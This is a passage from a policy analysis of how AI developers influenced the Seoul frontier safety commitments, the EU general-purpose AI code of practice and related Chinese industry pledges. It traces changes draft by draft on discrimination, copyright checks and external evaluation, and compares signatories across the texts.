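The third outcome is transparency. Companies will explain publicly how they carry out the commitments, unless this would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information "to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit". They should share the more sensitive details with trusted actors such as their home governments. They must also explain how, "if at all", outsiders help assess their models and frameworks, so a company that involves no outsiders can comply by saying so.

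### Which clauses match earlier frameworks?

Most paragraphs of the Seoul commitments had a counterpart in a company framework. The table compares the paragraphs, except the general promise to keep investing, with the first versions of Anthropic's and OpenAI's frameworks.

| Seoul commitment | Anthropic, September 2023 | OpenAI, December 2023 | What the company decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assess risks | Tests at every fourfold rise in effective compute and every three months | Tests whenever effective compute more than doubles | How often to test, and whether to use outside evaluators |
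| Set thresholds | Safety levels | Scores from low to critical | Where each threshold lies and how to define it |
| Apply safeguards | Security and release measures for each level | Tighter security for models that score high or above before safeguards | Which safeguards are enough |
| Stop if safeguards fall short | Pause training or delay release | No release above medium and no further development above high | Whether the remaining risk is acceptable |
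| Assign responsibility | A Responsible Scaling Officer who reports to the board | An advisory group, with the final decision left to company leaders | How to organise oversight |
| Be open with outsiders | Public test results "where possible" | Independent audits of test results | What to keep secret, and whether to involve outsiders |

Companies that already had a safety framework could meet much of the Seoul text by pointing to that framework. For example, OpenAI's *Paris Summit Update on Voluntary Commitments* (2025) reported on the company's progress by describing the same limits on release and development that OpenAI had adopted five months before the Seoul summit.

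Both the main text and a footnote give companies freedom over thresholds, which they may define by a model's capabilities, estimates of risk, the safeguards in place, the setting in which people will use the model or other relevant factors. This is broad enough that Anthropic could keep its levels, OpenAI its scores and Google DeepMind its critical capabilities. The footnote adds that it "should be possible to assess" whether a model has breached a threshold, but does not specify who should be able to do so. Tech Monitor's *AI safety commitments* noted that the signatories had not agreed on a common, precise definition.

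There was a reasonable case for this flexibility in 2024, because the science of testing was immature and a common threshold might have locked in a bad guess. But without one, two companies can comply while tolerating very different levels of risk, which makes the frameworks less useful as a common standard. Governments had no agreed threshold to offer instead. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* reports that, the day after the companies made their promises, ministers at the summit were still only aiming to develop proposals on severe risks with companies, academics and civil society.

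The companies' frameworks supplied the basic procedure for the Seoul commitments, but some of the wording probably came from the British guide of October 2023. The Seoul definition of frontier AI closely follows the guide's, which covers highly capable general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models". Both texts also refer to the "residual" risk that remains after safeguards, and to "internal accountability and governance".

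The Seoul text left out some of the British guide's more demanding ideas. Companies did not promise to tell the authorities when a model reaches a threshold, and instead of external verification, they agreed to explain what role outsiders play, "if at all". The companies may have objected to the stronger versions. Officials may also have chosen weaker terms to get sixteen companies from several continents to sign, including many that had never published a framework. The October guide was a list of options for companies to choose from, so the weaker Seoul terms did not undo an earlier agreement.

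### Who wrote the Seoul text?

No British official, company or adviser appears to have published a first-hand account of the drafting. The closest statements available differ on who deserves the credit. South Korea's science minister attributed the commitments to the companies working with the two governments. In the same UK government press release, Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the signatory Cohere, thanked the governments for their "leadership developing a framework". Beth Barnes, the founder of METR, praised their leadership in "establishing these commitments". All three statements are publicity, so they are weak evidence of who wrote what.

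AGORA's catalogue lists the text as proposed by a private-sector company, but does not name the company or give any evidence about the drafting.

The companies had an interest in the outcome. On the eve of the summit, Google DeepMind (2024) published its thoughts on how such meetings could advance "a common, global approach to frontier AI safety", three days after releasing its own framework. But companies could want a common approach, and practise it first, without drafting the commitments themselves. It is not publicly known who wrote the commitments.

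## How did model providers shape the EU code of practice?

The EU code, unlike the G7 and Seoul texts, went through three published drafts before the final version of July 2025. The drafters gave providers much of what they asked for on illegal discrimination and copyright. Providers also objected to compulsory outside testing of their models, but the drafters kept that requirement.

### Why the AI Act relied on a code

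The AI Act works like EU product safety law, which sets general requirements and leaves the detail to harmonised standards. CSIS's *The EU Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI* describes these as operational rules that European standards bodies write to show companies how to comply. General-purpose models did not fit this approach well. According to *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026), lawmakers added them late in the negotiations and left the duties vague. The standards bodies could not have supplied the details in time. A code was quicker to write and could be used until a standard was ready.

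Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate influence on EU policy, puts more weight on lobbying. *Coded for Privileged Access*, its April 2025 investigation of the code with the campaign group LobbyControl, argues that technology companies had already weakened the Act itself. It says negotiators cut most of the binding duties on general-purpose models during a 36-hour session in December 2023 and left important safeguards to a voluntary code. Both explanations could be true, since lawmakers who were short of time and companies that disliked detailed rules each had a reason to postpone the details.

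The duties that remained are brief. Providers must document their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training content. Providers of models with systemic risk must also evaluate those models, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, or basic arithmetic steps. But the Act does not list the systemic risks or specify what a good evaluation involves, so the code's drafters would decide much of what the law meant in practice.

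The Act also allows the AI Office to invite all model providers to help draw up the code (Article 56), while civil society, academics and other industries may "support the process". Gardhouse and colleagues read this as giving providers a leading role and everyone else a more limited one.

### What signing offers a provider

The Commission promised signatories less paperwork and more legal certainty. But *The General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice* (2025), a guide by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, notes that the code gives no presumption of conformity. A company gets that presumption if it follows a harmonised standard, and regulators must then treat it as compliant unless they can show otherwise.

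*EU Publishes Final Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, by the law firm William Fry, reports that the AI Office would also at first treat signatories who fell short of the code as acting in good faith, and help rather than penalise them. The Commission could not fine any provider under these rules until August 2026, so in the first year this promise protected signatories less than it seemed to.

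### How the drafting worked

The AI Office chose thirteen experts as chairs and vice-chairs of four working groups, and required them to have no financial interest in the outcome. One group covered transparency and copyright, which concern all providers. The other three dealt with systemic risk, covering risk assessment, technical safeguards and company governance.

The chairs wrote the text, and everyone else commented on it. The chairs held working group meetings, collected written comments through surveys, and met representatives of the member states and the European Parliament. The Commission counted about 1,000 participants, while Corporate Europe Observatory counted nearly 400 approved organisations. The figures probably differ because one organisation could send several people.

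| Stage | Date | Deadline for written comments | Submissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening consultation | Closed in September 2024 | September 2024 | 427 |
| First draft | 14 November 2024 | Two weeks after publication | 354 |
| Second draft | 19 December 2024 | 15 January 2025 | 336 |
| Third draft | 11 March 2025 | 30 March 2025 | Not given in the drafts |
| Final code | 10 July 2025 | None | None |

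The timetable was tight for anyone without a policy team, and the last two versions came out late. The third draft was due in the week of 17 February and appeared about three weeks late, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission finally publishes its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The chairs published no further draft between March and July, when the final code came out more than two months after its legal deadline of 2 May.

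The most useful record is the European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024), because the chairs added boxes explaining many of their changes. Some boxes describe providers' objections. Providers worried that sending the AI Office a safety report on each model would turn into a system of prior approval, so the chairs clarified that the report was due only when the model went on the market. Providers also complained that there was no clear standard for estimating the computing power a training run would use, so the chairs tied the estimates to best practice or official guidance where it existed.

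Changes like these are normal in a consultation, but they show that providers were influencing the text by December 2024, well before the public dispute over lobbying.

### Who had access to the drafters

Providers had their own workshops with the chairs. According to Corporate Europe Observatory, fifteen of the companies reportedly invited, nearly half the total, were from the United States, including Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. The European companies included Mistral AI. About 350 other organisations had no access to these workshops. The campaign groups' sources said the organisers had promised to circulate the minutes but had not done so.

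The other participants attended working group meetings and crowded plenary sessions. They submitted questions in advance through an online tool and voted for the ones they wanted answered. The AI Office normally considered the ten most popular, though sources told the campaign groups that it sometimes avoided controversial ones. Dinah van der Geest of Article 19, a freedom of expression organisation, said there was no chat function and participants could react to speakers only with emojis. They could apply for speaking slots, but the deadline sometimes passed before they had seen the document under discussion.

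Civil society groups had asked for their own workshop but got one only after the third draft. At that point, van der Geest said, the organisers told them that only minor changes were still possible. Nicole Pfister Fetz, secretary general of the European Writers' Council, asked for a list of participants so that she could find allies. She never received one, so she copied names from the screen during meetings and looked them up afterwards.

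The Commission rejected the charge of unequal treatment. Its spokesperson Thomas Regnier told Euronews that nobody had received any "structural favouring" and that all participants had the same opportunity to take part "through the same channels" (Kroet, *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice*). The campaign groups relied partly on anonymous insiders, but Regnier's claim about channels is hard to reconcile with the second and third drafts, which both list "provider workshops led by Chairs and Vice-Chairs" as a separate part of the process.

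Google made the opposite complaint in a private meeting with the Commission in January 2025, saying that other stakeholders "heavily outweighed" model developers. A lobby paper in the German parliament's register, *Summary of the AI Act Code of Practice*, made a related point, describing the working group leaders as members of civil society. Providers were indeed fewer than one in ten of the approved organisations, but participants did not vote on the text. Large groups could push their questions up the list at a plenary, while providers could explain in workshops exactly which words they wanted changed.

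The organisers had a fair reason to meet providers separately, since providers know how their models work and would carry the duties, and the Act puts them first. Jimmy Farrell of Pour Demain, a European think tank, told the campaign groups that the arrangement could be seen as a compromise, because the AI Office had included civil society though the law did not require it. The organisers could still have published the minutes, or held a workshop for civil society while the text was open to larger changes.

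### The consultants and the Ombudsman complaint

The AI Office hired three organisations to help run the process: Wavestone, a French consultancy; Intellera, an Italian one; and the Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS), a Brussels think tank. All three had ties to companies that the code would cover.

Microsoft chose Wavestone in 2023 to help introduce its Copilot assistant in French companies, and gave it a partner award at the end of 2024, while Wavestone was working for the AI Office. Accenture, which works closely with Amazon, Google and Microsoft, bought Intellera in April 2024. CEPS's corporate members, who pay between €15,000 and €30,000 a year, included Amazon's cloud division, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft.

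These ties would matter most if the consultants had influenced the wording. Insiders told the campaign groups that the consultants organised meetings, handled communications, and reviewed or summarised written comments for the drafters. Someone who summarises hundreds of submissions can affect which points the drafters notice, but the campaign groups identified no clause that changed because of the consultants. Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management who has studied EU rules on conflicts of interest, told them that the ties did not automatically amount to a conflict, though he thought they could still be a political problem.

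In June 2025 the two groups announced a complaint to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration by EU institutions. They argued that the Commission should have rejected contractors with a commercial interest in the rules, Kroet reported in *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code*. The complaint focused on Wavestone and Intellera. According to Table.Media's *GPAI Code of Conduct* (2025), the groups said that the Commission had not answered their follow-up questions. No decision appears to be public.

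### The claim of access to a late text

The four months without a public draft led to the more serious allegation that a few leading American companies had received bilateral meetings and exclusive access to the latest version. Nemitz and Oueslati (2025) made it in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* on 30 June 2025, ten days before the code appeared. Paul Nemitz had recently retired as a senior Commission official, and Amin Oueslati worked on European AI policy at The Future Society, a nonprofit.

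Their opinion piece does not name the companies that saw the text or explain how the authors knew. *Regulating AI Agents* repeats the concern, but it cites this piece and shares an author, Oueslati, so it is not independent confirmation. The similar allegation that Benifei and his colleagues made in July also relied on what others had reported.

If only providers saw and commented on a nearly finished text, as alleged, that matters more than the workshops. Their comments would not have competed with hundreds of others, as comments on an early draft do, and opponents would have had little time to respond.

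### Three provisions, draft by draft

Both the companies and the campaign groups described the changes in ways that suited them, so it helps to compare the drafts themselves.

| | First draft | Second draft | Third draft | Final code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large-scale illegal discrimination | Listed as a systemic risk | One of five risks that signatories must treat as systemic | Moved to a list of other risks for possible consideration | Not among the four risks that signatories must always treat as systemic |
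| Checks on copyright in other people's datasets | Reasonable checks before signing a contract | Seek assurances, judge whether they are plausible and, if they fall short, examine samples | Try to find out whether web crawlers obeyed robots.txt | No such measure |
| External evaluation before release | Sufficient independent testing, with little detail | Required under set conditions | Required unless the model is sufficiently safe | Required, with exemptions |

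### Illegal discrimination

The first draft listed large-scale illegal discrimination as a systemic risk (Mondaq, *EU unveils first draft of general-purpose AI code of practice*). The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT, 2024), which campaigns for civil liberties online, complained that the draft put discrimination last in the list and treated it narrowly.

The second draft kept large-scale illegal discrimination among the five risks that signatories would have had to treat as systemic. The other four were cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, large-scale manipulation and loss of human oversight. The draft's example of discrimination was the widespread use of a model in important automated decisions, where one bias could affect many people.

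Google and Microsoft then sent member states lobby papers asking for discrimination to become an optional risk. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, which saw the papers, found that the two companies had used identical wording. Two competitors are unlikely to have written the same sentences by chance, so they probably either coordinated or copied from a common source.

The third draft made the change model providers wanted. A signatory would need to consider discrimination only if the risk was reasonably foreseeable and specific to the model's high-impact capabilities, meaning those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. CDT's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) quotes the drafters' stated reason, which was that such risks were "better addressed through other parts of the AI Act or other laws", including data protection law.

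The drafters had a legal argument that discrimination fell outside the Act's definition of systemic risk. The Act defines a systemic risk as one specific to high-impact capabilities, and much weaker models can discriminate too. CDT disagreed, pointing to research suggesting that larger models can be more prejudiced against speakers of a dialect even as they understand the dialect better, which would link the problem to capability. It also argued that existing laws did not deal with risks that arise in the model itself.

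The second draft had a main list of systemic risks, which included discrimination, and a second list, which signatories committed to consider when looking for further systemic risks. Child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images were on the second list. The third draft weakened both lists, and it downgraded discrimination the most because discrimination had been on the main one. Some critics of the third draft made the second sound stronger or weaker than it was. 5Rights Foundation's *Civil society's urgent warning* (2025), a joint letter from civil society groups, protested that the third draft had downgraded fundamental rights, child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images to voluntary measures, but the last two had not been on the second draft's main list. Van der Geest described the second list as optional, although signatories had to commit to considering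 it.

The final code did not restore discrimination to the main list. Its safety chapter requires signatories to treat four risks as systemic: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Signatories must also consider broader types of risk, with discrimination among the examples, and decide which are systemic for their model. A provider can therefore examine discrimination briefly and conclude that it is not a systemic risk for its model.

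The order of events suggests that lobbying mattered. The drafters kept the risk through two drafts, then demoted it in the next version after two large providers asked them to. But the AI Office had already warned in the second draft that parts of the risk list might belong in separate guidelines, and the definition in the Act gave the drafters another reason to demote the risk. The lobby papers may have either persuaded them or supported a change they were already considering.

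### Copyright checks

EU copyright law makes an exception for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large amounts of material, when the user has lawful access to the works. Rightsholders can opt out, for example through machine-readable instructions on a website. AI developers rely on this exception when they train models on copyrighted work. When they get a dataset from someone else, they may not know whether the people who compiled it respected the opt-outs or copied pirated material.

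The first draft asked signatories to carry out reasonable due diligence before signing a contract for such a dataset. COMMUNIA (2024), an association that defends the public domain, thought the draft's general copyright policy was nearly right but said the parts on datasets and model outputs needed closer analysis.

The second draft was much more demanding. For private datasets, signatories would make reasonable efforts to get assurances about the copyright status of the contents, lawful access and compliance with the limits of the mining exception, and then consider whether those assurances were plausible. Where assurances were insufficient, especially for public datasets, signatories would study the dataset's description and a random sample of its contents. The draft's performance indicators included records of this work, with some relief for small companies.

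Google and Microsoft objected that the draft's copyright measures would make them "demonstrate proof of compliance" and would reverse the burden of proof in copyright law. They exaggerated, because the draft called for reasonable and proportionate efforts and stated that signatories did not have to check datasets work by work. But the draft would still have created written records of what a company knew about its training data, which rightsholders might have tried to obtain for a lawsuit.

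Peukert and Castets-Renard, who led the work on copyright, reduced the due diligence to one narrow question in *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). They asked signatories only to make reasonable efforts to find out whether the crawlers that had collected the data obeyed robots.txt, a file on a website that tells automated programs which pages to avoid. A signatory could ask the supplier or check its website. This would do little to expose a dataset of pirated books, since a crawler can obey robots.txt on a website that has no right to publish them.

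The campaign groups were right about this change, but they wrongly reported that a prohibition on infringing uses of a model had turned into reasonable efforts to reduce infringing output. The second draft contained two separate measures. One asked providers to make their best efforts to stop models reproducing protected works, and the third draft weakened this to reasonable efforts against repeated infringement. The other required providers to prohibit infringing uses in their terms of service, and the third draft kept it, with a new exemption for open-source models.

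The third draft weakened other copyright measures. It only encouraged signatories to publish a summary of their copyright policy, which had previously been a commitment. The commitment not to crawl pirate websites had covered "widely known" ones in the second draft, but now covered only those that European courts or authorities had identified. Rightsholders could complain that a company had broken the code, but the draft dropped the procedure for complaining that a company had used a particular work without permission.

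The third draft made one rule firmer by barring signatories from bypassing paywalls and similar barriers when crawling the web. The second draft had called for reasonable efforts to ensure lawful access to protected works.

The final code, the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Copyright* (2025), dropped even the robots.txt question, so it has no measure on third-party datasets. It keeps the rules on crawling and the main commitment to have a copyright policy. It also reverses one of the third draft's concessions by requiring proportionate technical safeguards against infringing output, whether or not the infringement is repeated.

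The chapter states that its measures do not affect compliance with EU copyright law, so a company that trains on pirated books can still be sued. But providers avoided a commitment to investigate the datasets they get from others. The final code is weaker than the first draft on this provision. The drafters moved towards the industry's position more clearly here than on discrimination, because they first strengthened the measure and then removed it after companies objected.

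### External evaluation

The first draft proposed that independent experts test the most capable models before and after release. Providers argued that there were too few qualified testers, that testing could be unnecessary and burdensome, and that making it compulsory might turn it into a form of prior approval. Some respondents wanted testing to be entirely voluntary, while others wanted stricter requirements than the draft's.

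The chairs sought a compromise in the second draft. A provider would need outside assessors for a particular systemic risk if it could not show that its model posed no additional risk beyond models already on the EU market, or if it lacked the expertise or information to assess the risk itself. A provider that looked for qualified assessors in good faith and found none could use its own staff and explain why.

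The draft required that assessors be sufficiently independent, have enough time, information and access to the model, and be able to report their results independently. Providers would include the assessments in their reports to the AI Office, but could disagree with them and release the model anyway. The chairs pointed to this freedom when they responded to fears of prior approval.

The same draft included testing after release, with a "safe harbour" to protect researchers from retaliation if they followed agreed rules. Few respondents had objected to this part. One suggested indicator was whether researchers were given access within 30 days of a formal request.

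The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) removed all performance indicators from the code, including the 30-day figure. It kept external assessment as a commitment both before and after release, but exempted models from the pre-release assessment if the provider could show they were sufficiently safe.

The final code also kept the requirement that signatories have qualified independent evaluators test a model for systemic risks before release, unless the model is at least as safe as a suitable reference model or an early search for evaluators fails. These exemptions leave room for dispute, since the provider first judges whether its new model resembles an older one. Signatories must also give outside researchers free access to released models and protect them against retaliation. The July 2025 commitment was still close to the December 2024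 version, and more specific than the one in the first draft.

Providers may have fought harder over copyright. A nonprofit representative who followed the talks told Corporate Europe Observatory that companies had resisted external evaluation and risk mitigation, but that "it is nothing compared to what we have seen on copyright". Copyright checks could have exposed companies to lawsuits over models they had already trained, whereas several large developers already let outsiders test some of their models. The drafters' priorities may also have mattered.

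### The leverage of a signature

The Commission needed the largest providers to sign. "If they don't sign the Code, it's going to be a joke," an anonymous civil society representative told the campaign groups, adding that the drafters wanted to give companies just enough to get them to sign. Nemitz and Oueslati also argued that some people in the EU had come to measure the code's success by how many large companies signed it, so companies could weaken the text by threatening not to sign.

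Meta threatened early on not to sign the code. It called the second draft "regulatory overreach" in a confidential lobby paper, and its chief lobbyist said it would not sign without significant changes, according to the campaign groups. Nemitz and Oueslati instead describe Meta as having refused outright in February 2025. The difference matters because a company can use its signature to bargain only while it might still sign. Google also cast doubt on its own participation.

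Governments and European businesses added to the pressure. At a summit in Paris in February 2025, the American vice president, JD Vance, warned that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry. The US Mission to the EU later sent the Commission a letter opposing the code, which the Commission confirmed receiving. News of the letter came out in late April, weeks after the third draft, so the letter probably does not explain the changes in that draft. The Commission's priorities had already moved in the same direction. At the Paris summit, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, promised that the code would not create "any extra burden".

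BusinessEurope, the main European employers' federation, told the Swedish government that copyright was the code's "make or break" chapter. On 3 July 2025, a week before the code appeared, more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral AI, asked in an open letter for a two-year pause in important parts of the AI Act. The Commission refused, and the duties for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August as planned.

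The Commission had some leverage of its own, because the Act applied to providers whether or not they signed. It could give the code general validity across the EU through an implementing act, a type of binding decision, or set common rules if the code failed. Nemitz and Oueslati argued that it could even adopt a stricter version without the companies' signatures. These options would have been slow and politically difficult, but they made a refusal to sign less damaging than it would have been at Seoul, where no law backed the text.

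AI, Data & Analytics Network's *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* reports that Virkkunen presented the finished code as "co-designed by AI stakeholders" and "aligned with their needs". She was trying to persuade providers to sign, and her wording suggests she thought their involvement would help.

The Commission has since taken the position that it can only approve or reject the code as a whole. A member of the European Parliament had complained that the Act requires providers to keep information on their models' energy use up to date, while the code seems to excuse them in some circumstances. In 2026 the European Ombudswoman opened an inquiry and asked the Commission to explain its position, according to the European Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman asks Commission for clarity on guidelines assisting AI Act implementation*. If the Commission is right, it cannot correct one of the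 drafters' concessions without rejecting the whole code, which gives providers more reason to seek concessions during the drafting.

### Who signed and who refused

Twenty-four providers, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, had signed the code by the time Gardhouse and colleagues wrote in 2026. The Commission's August 2025 list of signatories also included Aleph Alpha, Amazon, Cohere, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and several much smaller companies. Google signed despite its earlier doubts, and Mistral signed within weeks of asking for a pause in the law.

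xAI, which signed only the safety and security chapter, said that it supported AI safety but considered the copyright provisions an overreach, even after the drafters had removed the checks on third-party datasets.

Meta confirmed on 18 July 2025 that it would not sign the code. It argued, much as it had about the second draft, that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the AI Act. Meta had accepted the White House pledge and the Seoul commitments, neither of which was enforced by a regulator.

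## Which firms and countries took part, and which took the text as given?

A company can sign a text it did not shape, or lobby over the drafts and then refuse to sign, as Meta did with the EU code. The table below therefore records signatures separately from evidence of influence.

Companies signed the White House pledge in two rounds in 2023. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) records a third round in July 2024, when Apple joined. The G7 code has no comparable list of signatories. The nearest equivalent to signing it is pledging to report under the OECD's framework, which thirteen companies had done by the launch in February 2025, according to the OECD (2025). A company marked "Not at launch" may have reported later. Some companies may be unable to report, because the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework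 2.0* limits participation to organisations in jurisdictions that meet certain conditions.

The consultation column covers executives who, according to press reports, attended White House meetings before the pledge, members of the OECD task force on reporting, and companies reportedly invited to the EU workshops. There is no similar public evidence for Seoul. "No" means that the company is not on the list. For the EU code, this is the September 2026 list.

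| Company | Content from its own practice | Evidence of consultation | White House pledge | G7 reporting | Seoul | EU code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, OpenAI | Pledge and early safety frameworks | Pledge, G7 reporting, EU code | Start | Start | Start | Start |
| Google | Pledge; its framework came days before Seoul | Pledge, G7 reporting, EU code | Start | Start | Start | Start |
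| Microsoft | Pledge | Pledge, G7 reporting, EU code | Start | Start | Start | Start |
| Amazon | Pledge | G7 reporting, EU code | Start | Start | Start | Start |
| Meta | Pledge | G7 reporting, EU code | Start | No report listed | Start | Refused |
| Inflection | Pledge | Unknown | Start | Not at launch | Start | No |
| Cohere, IBM | None known | Unknown | Later | Not at launch | Start | Start |
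| Nvidia | None known | Unknown | Later | Not at launch | Later | No |
| Salesforce | None known | Unknown | Later | Start | No | No |
| Adobe, Palantir, Scale AI, Stability AI | None known | Unknown | Later | Not at launch | No | No |
| Apple | None known | EU code | Later | Not at launch | No | No |
| Mistral AI | None known | G7 reporting, EU code | No | Pledged in 2026 | Start | Start |
| xAI | None known | Unknown | No | Not at launch | Start | Start, one chapter |
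| G42, Technology Innovation Institute | None known | Unknown | No | Not at launch | Start | No |
| Naver, Samsung | None known | Unknown | No | Not at launch | Start | No |
| Zhipu | None known | Unknown | No | Not at launch | Start | No |
| Magic, MiniMax, 01.ai | None known | Unknown | No | Not at launch | Later | No |
| Alibaba, DeepSeek, Tencent | None known | Unknown | No | Not at launch | No | No |
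| NEC and six other Japanese companies | None known | NEC on G7 reporting; others unknown | No | Start | No | No |
| Aleph Alpha | None known | Unknown | No | Not at launch | No | Start |

Only Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI joined everything at the first opportunity. All five are American, and all made the original pledge in July 2023.

Elsewhere, companies tended to join the text their own government had sponsored. Seven of the thirteen that first pledged to report on the Japanese-led G7 code are Japanese, and none of those seven appears on the other lists. South Korea's Naver and Samsung signed the Seoul commitments. A government can most easily persuade companies it already deals with, so a company may be missing from a list only because nobody pressed it to join.

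### The newcomers at Seoul

Nine of the sixteen original Seoul signatories had already made the White House pledge of July 2023. The other seven were Mistral, Naver, Samsung, xAI, Zhipu and two organisations from the United Arab Emirates, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute. By signing the Seoul commitments, these seven also affirmed the earlier pledge. OpenAI already had a safety framework, but G42 and Naver had to write one.

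The companies' statements in the UK government press release fit this division. Amazon's representative called the commitments "the culmination of a multi-year effort to establish global norms", while G42 was "proud to join this coalition" and the head of the Technology Innovation Institute was delighted to join the other companies. These statements are courtesies, but none of the newcomers quoted claimed credit for the text. The release has no statement from Mistral, Naver or Samsung.

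Because Mistral advised the OECD and reportedly had access to the EU workshops, it is hard to call it an outsider in general. It may have had no influence on the Seoul text but a good deal on the EU code, so "rule-taker" is more useful for describing a company's relation to one text than the company itself.

Naver's position is uncertain for another reason. Its home government co-hosted the summit and credited companies, without naming them, with helping to establish the commitments. Naver and Samsung could each have discussed the text with officials in Seoul without leaving a public trace. G42 and Zhipu had no such connection to the hosts.

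None of the newcomers had to accept another company's thresholds. Zhipu took the form of the document from others but kept control of most of the content, so it is a rule-taker in a much weaker sense than a company that must meet a competitor's numerical limit.

### Late signatures

Nvidia, Magic, MiniMax and 01.ai joined the Seoul list on 7 February 2025, three days before the Paris summit. Nvidia mainly designs chips, and Magic is a Californian company trying to automate coding and research. MiniMax makes chatbots that play characters, among other products, and 01.ai specialises in open-source language models. The British technology ministry did not answer MLex's request for comment, so it is unclear whether the government approached the companies or they approached the government.

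These four companies were rule-takers only if nobody consulted them before May 2024, and there is some reason to doubt that for the two Chinese companies, MiniMax and 01.ai. *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (Singer, 2025) reports that the creators of the Seoul commitments approached Chinese companies before the summit, but it does not name the companies or give a source. If MiniMax or 01.ai was among them, it may have chosen to wait.

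A company could have been invited to sign without being invited to help draft the text. If it first saw a finished text in May 2024, it would have had no more influence by signing at once than by signing the following February. To tell which companies could have shaped the text, we would need to know when the organisers contacted each one and whether the organisers were still willing to change the wording at that point.

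The White House changed its pledge between rounds. Wang and colleagues point out that the version for the September signatories covered models more powerful than the company's own best, rather than the industry's best. This was stricter for a company behind the frontier, because the pledge could cover its next model even if that model fell short of GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. It is not known whether officials or companies proposed the change.

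The fit was still poor for some of the later signatories. Wang and colleagues argue that a promise to protect model weights makes little sense for companies that mostly don't develop models. The September text, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), recognises that responsibilities differ with a company's role but does not adjust the individual promises to each role. This mismatch is better evidence than the signing date that the later companies took the text as given, because they accepted terms designed for a different kind of business.

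Companies that sign late can also gain some influence over how a text is interpreted and applied, even if they had no part in drafting it. According to the European Commission, signatories of the EU code have set up a taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, to help apply the code consistently.

The EU list of signatories began with 26 companies, Kroet (2025) reported. The European Commission listed 28 in April 2026, plus xAI for one chapter, and 21 plus xAI in September. Eight little-known companies were no longer listed and one was new, but all the large developers that had signed remained. The Commission's page does not explain the changes. No Chinese developer has signed, nor have G42, Naver, Nvidia or Samsung. Their absence is weak evidence that they refused, because a company that does not place a general-purpose model on the EU market has no compliance to demonstrate by signing.

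### Did Chinese developers adopt the Seoul model?

Zhipu was the only Chinese company on the original Seoul list. In December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek, Huawei, Tencent and Zhipu, signed a domestic text, the China AI Industry Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024). The alliance is an industry group guided by China's industry ministry. A think tank under the same ministry, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), announced the commitments.

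Singer thinks the Seoul commitments directly inspired the Chinese text, because the two contain similar promises and sometimes identical language. The identical language is weaker evidence than it was for the G7 code, because a translator may have chosen English phrases already familiar from Western documents. The similar promises are easier to assess than the wording.

| Subject | Seoul, May 2024 | China, December 2024 |
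|---|---|---|
| Limits on risk | Thresholds for severe risks, with an explanation of how the company chose them | "Realistic safety risk baselines", with no explicit promise to publish them |
| If safeguards are inadequate | Do not develop or deploy the model | No equivalent |
| Testing | Assess severe risks before release and, as appropriate, before and during training | Red-team before release or update; test reliability in fields such as healthcare and finance |
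| Security | Unreleased model weights and insider threats | Training data, users' data and infrastructure |
| Open-source models | No separate measure | "Appropriate safety measures" |
| Public information | A published safety framework | Capabilities, fields of use, limitations and risks |

Most of what the Chinese text shares with the Seoul commitments, such as red-teaming and disclosing a model's limitations, was already in the White House pledge. The Chinese text only partly matches what the Seoul commitments added. The Chinese companies promised to set baselines and describe how they would deal with risks, which is close to part of a safety framework, but they did not promise to stop if their safeguards fell short.

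Singer acknowledges this difference and suggests an economic reason for it. Red lines could have looked too restrictive when the Chinese government wanted to show that it welcomed AI. He also sees a political reason for writing a separate text. In his view, ideas about governance last longer in China if they have recognisably Chinese roots, so a domestic text prepares the way for an international one. China had announced its Global AI Governance Initiative two weeks before it signed the Bletchley Declaration, the statement on AI risks that governments agreed at Britain's 2023 summit.

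Later events partly support him. MiniMax and 01.ai signed the Chinese commitments under their legal names and joined the Seoul list two months later. But Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek, Huawei and Tencent have signed only the Chinese text.

A Chinese company may also have more reason to take the domestic text seriously, because its regulator may later turn what it signs into law. Singer notes that recommendations and an industry pledge from the same alliance in 2019 and 2020 became the basis for Chinese regulations on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes.

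In July 2025 the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), a network of Chinese research institutions, issued an expanded version, the *China Artificial Intelligence Security and Safety Commitments Framework* (2025). It adds a seventh commitment, on international cooperation, and a passage on preventing the misuse of AI in high-risk settings. It drops a line from the December version about studying bias, discrimination and "uncontrollable elements" in AI agents and robots. Like the December version, it contains no promise to withhold a dangerous model.

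*Is China Serious About AI Safety?* (Elmgren, Singer and Guest, 2025) says that DeepSeek was conspicuously absent from this second round. A reader disputes this in a comment under the article, saying that the new text was a plan for future work and that companies had not yet had a chance to sign it. CnAISDA's published version lists no companies, which supports the reader, so DeepSeek's absence should not count as a refusal.

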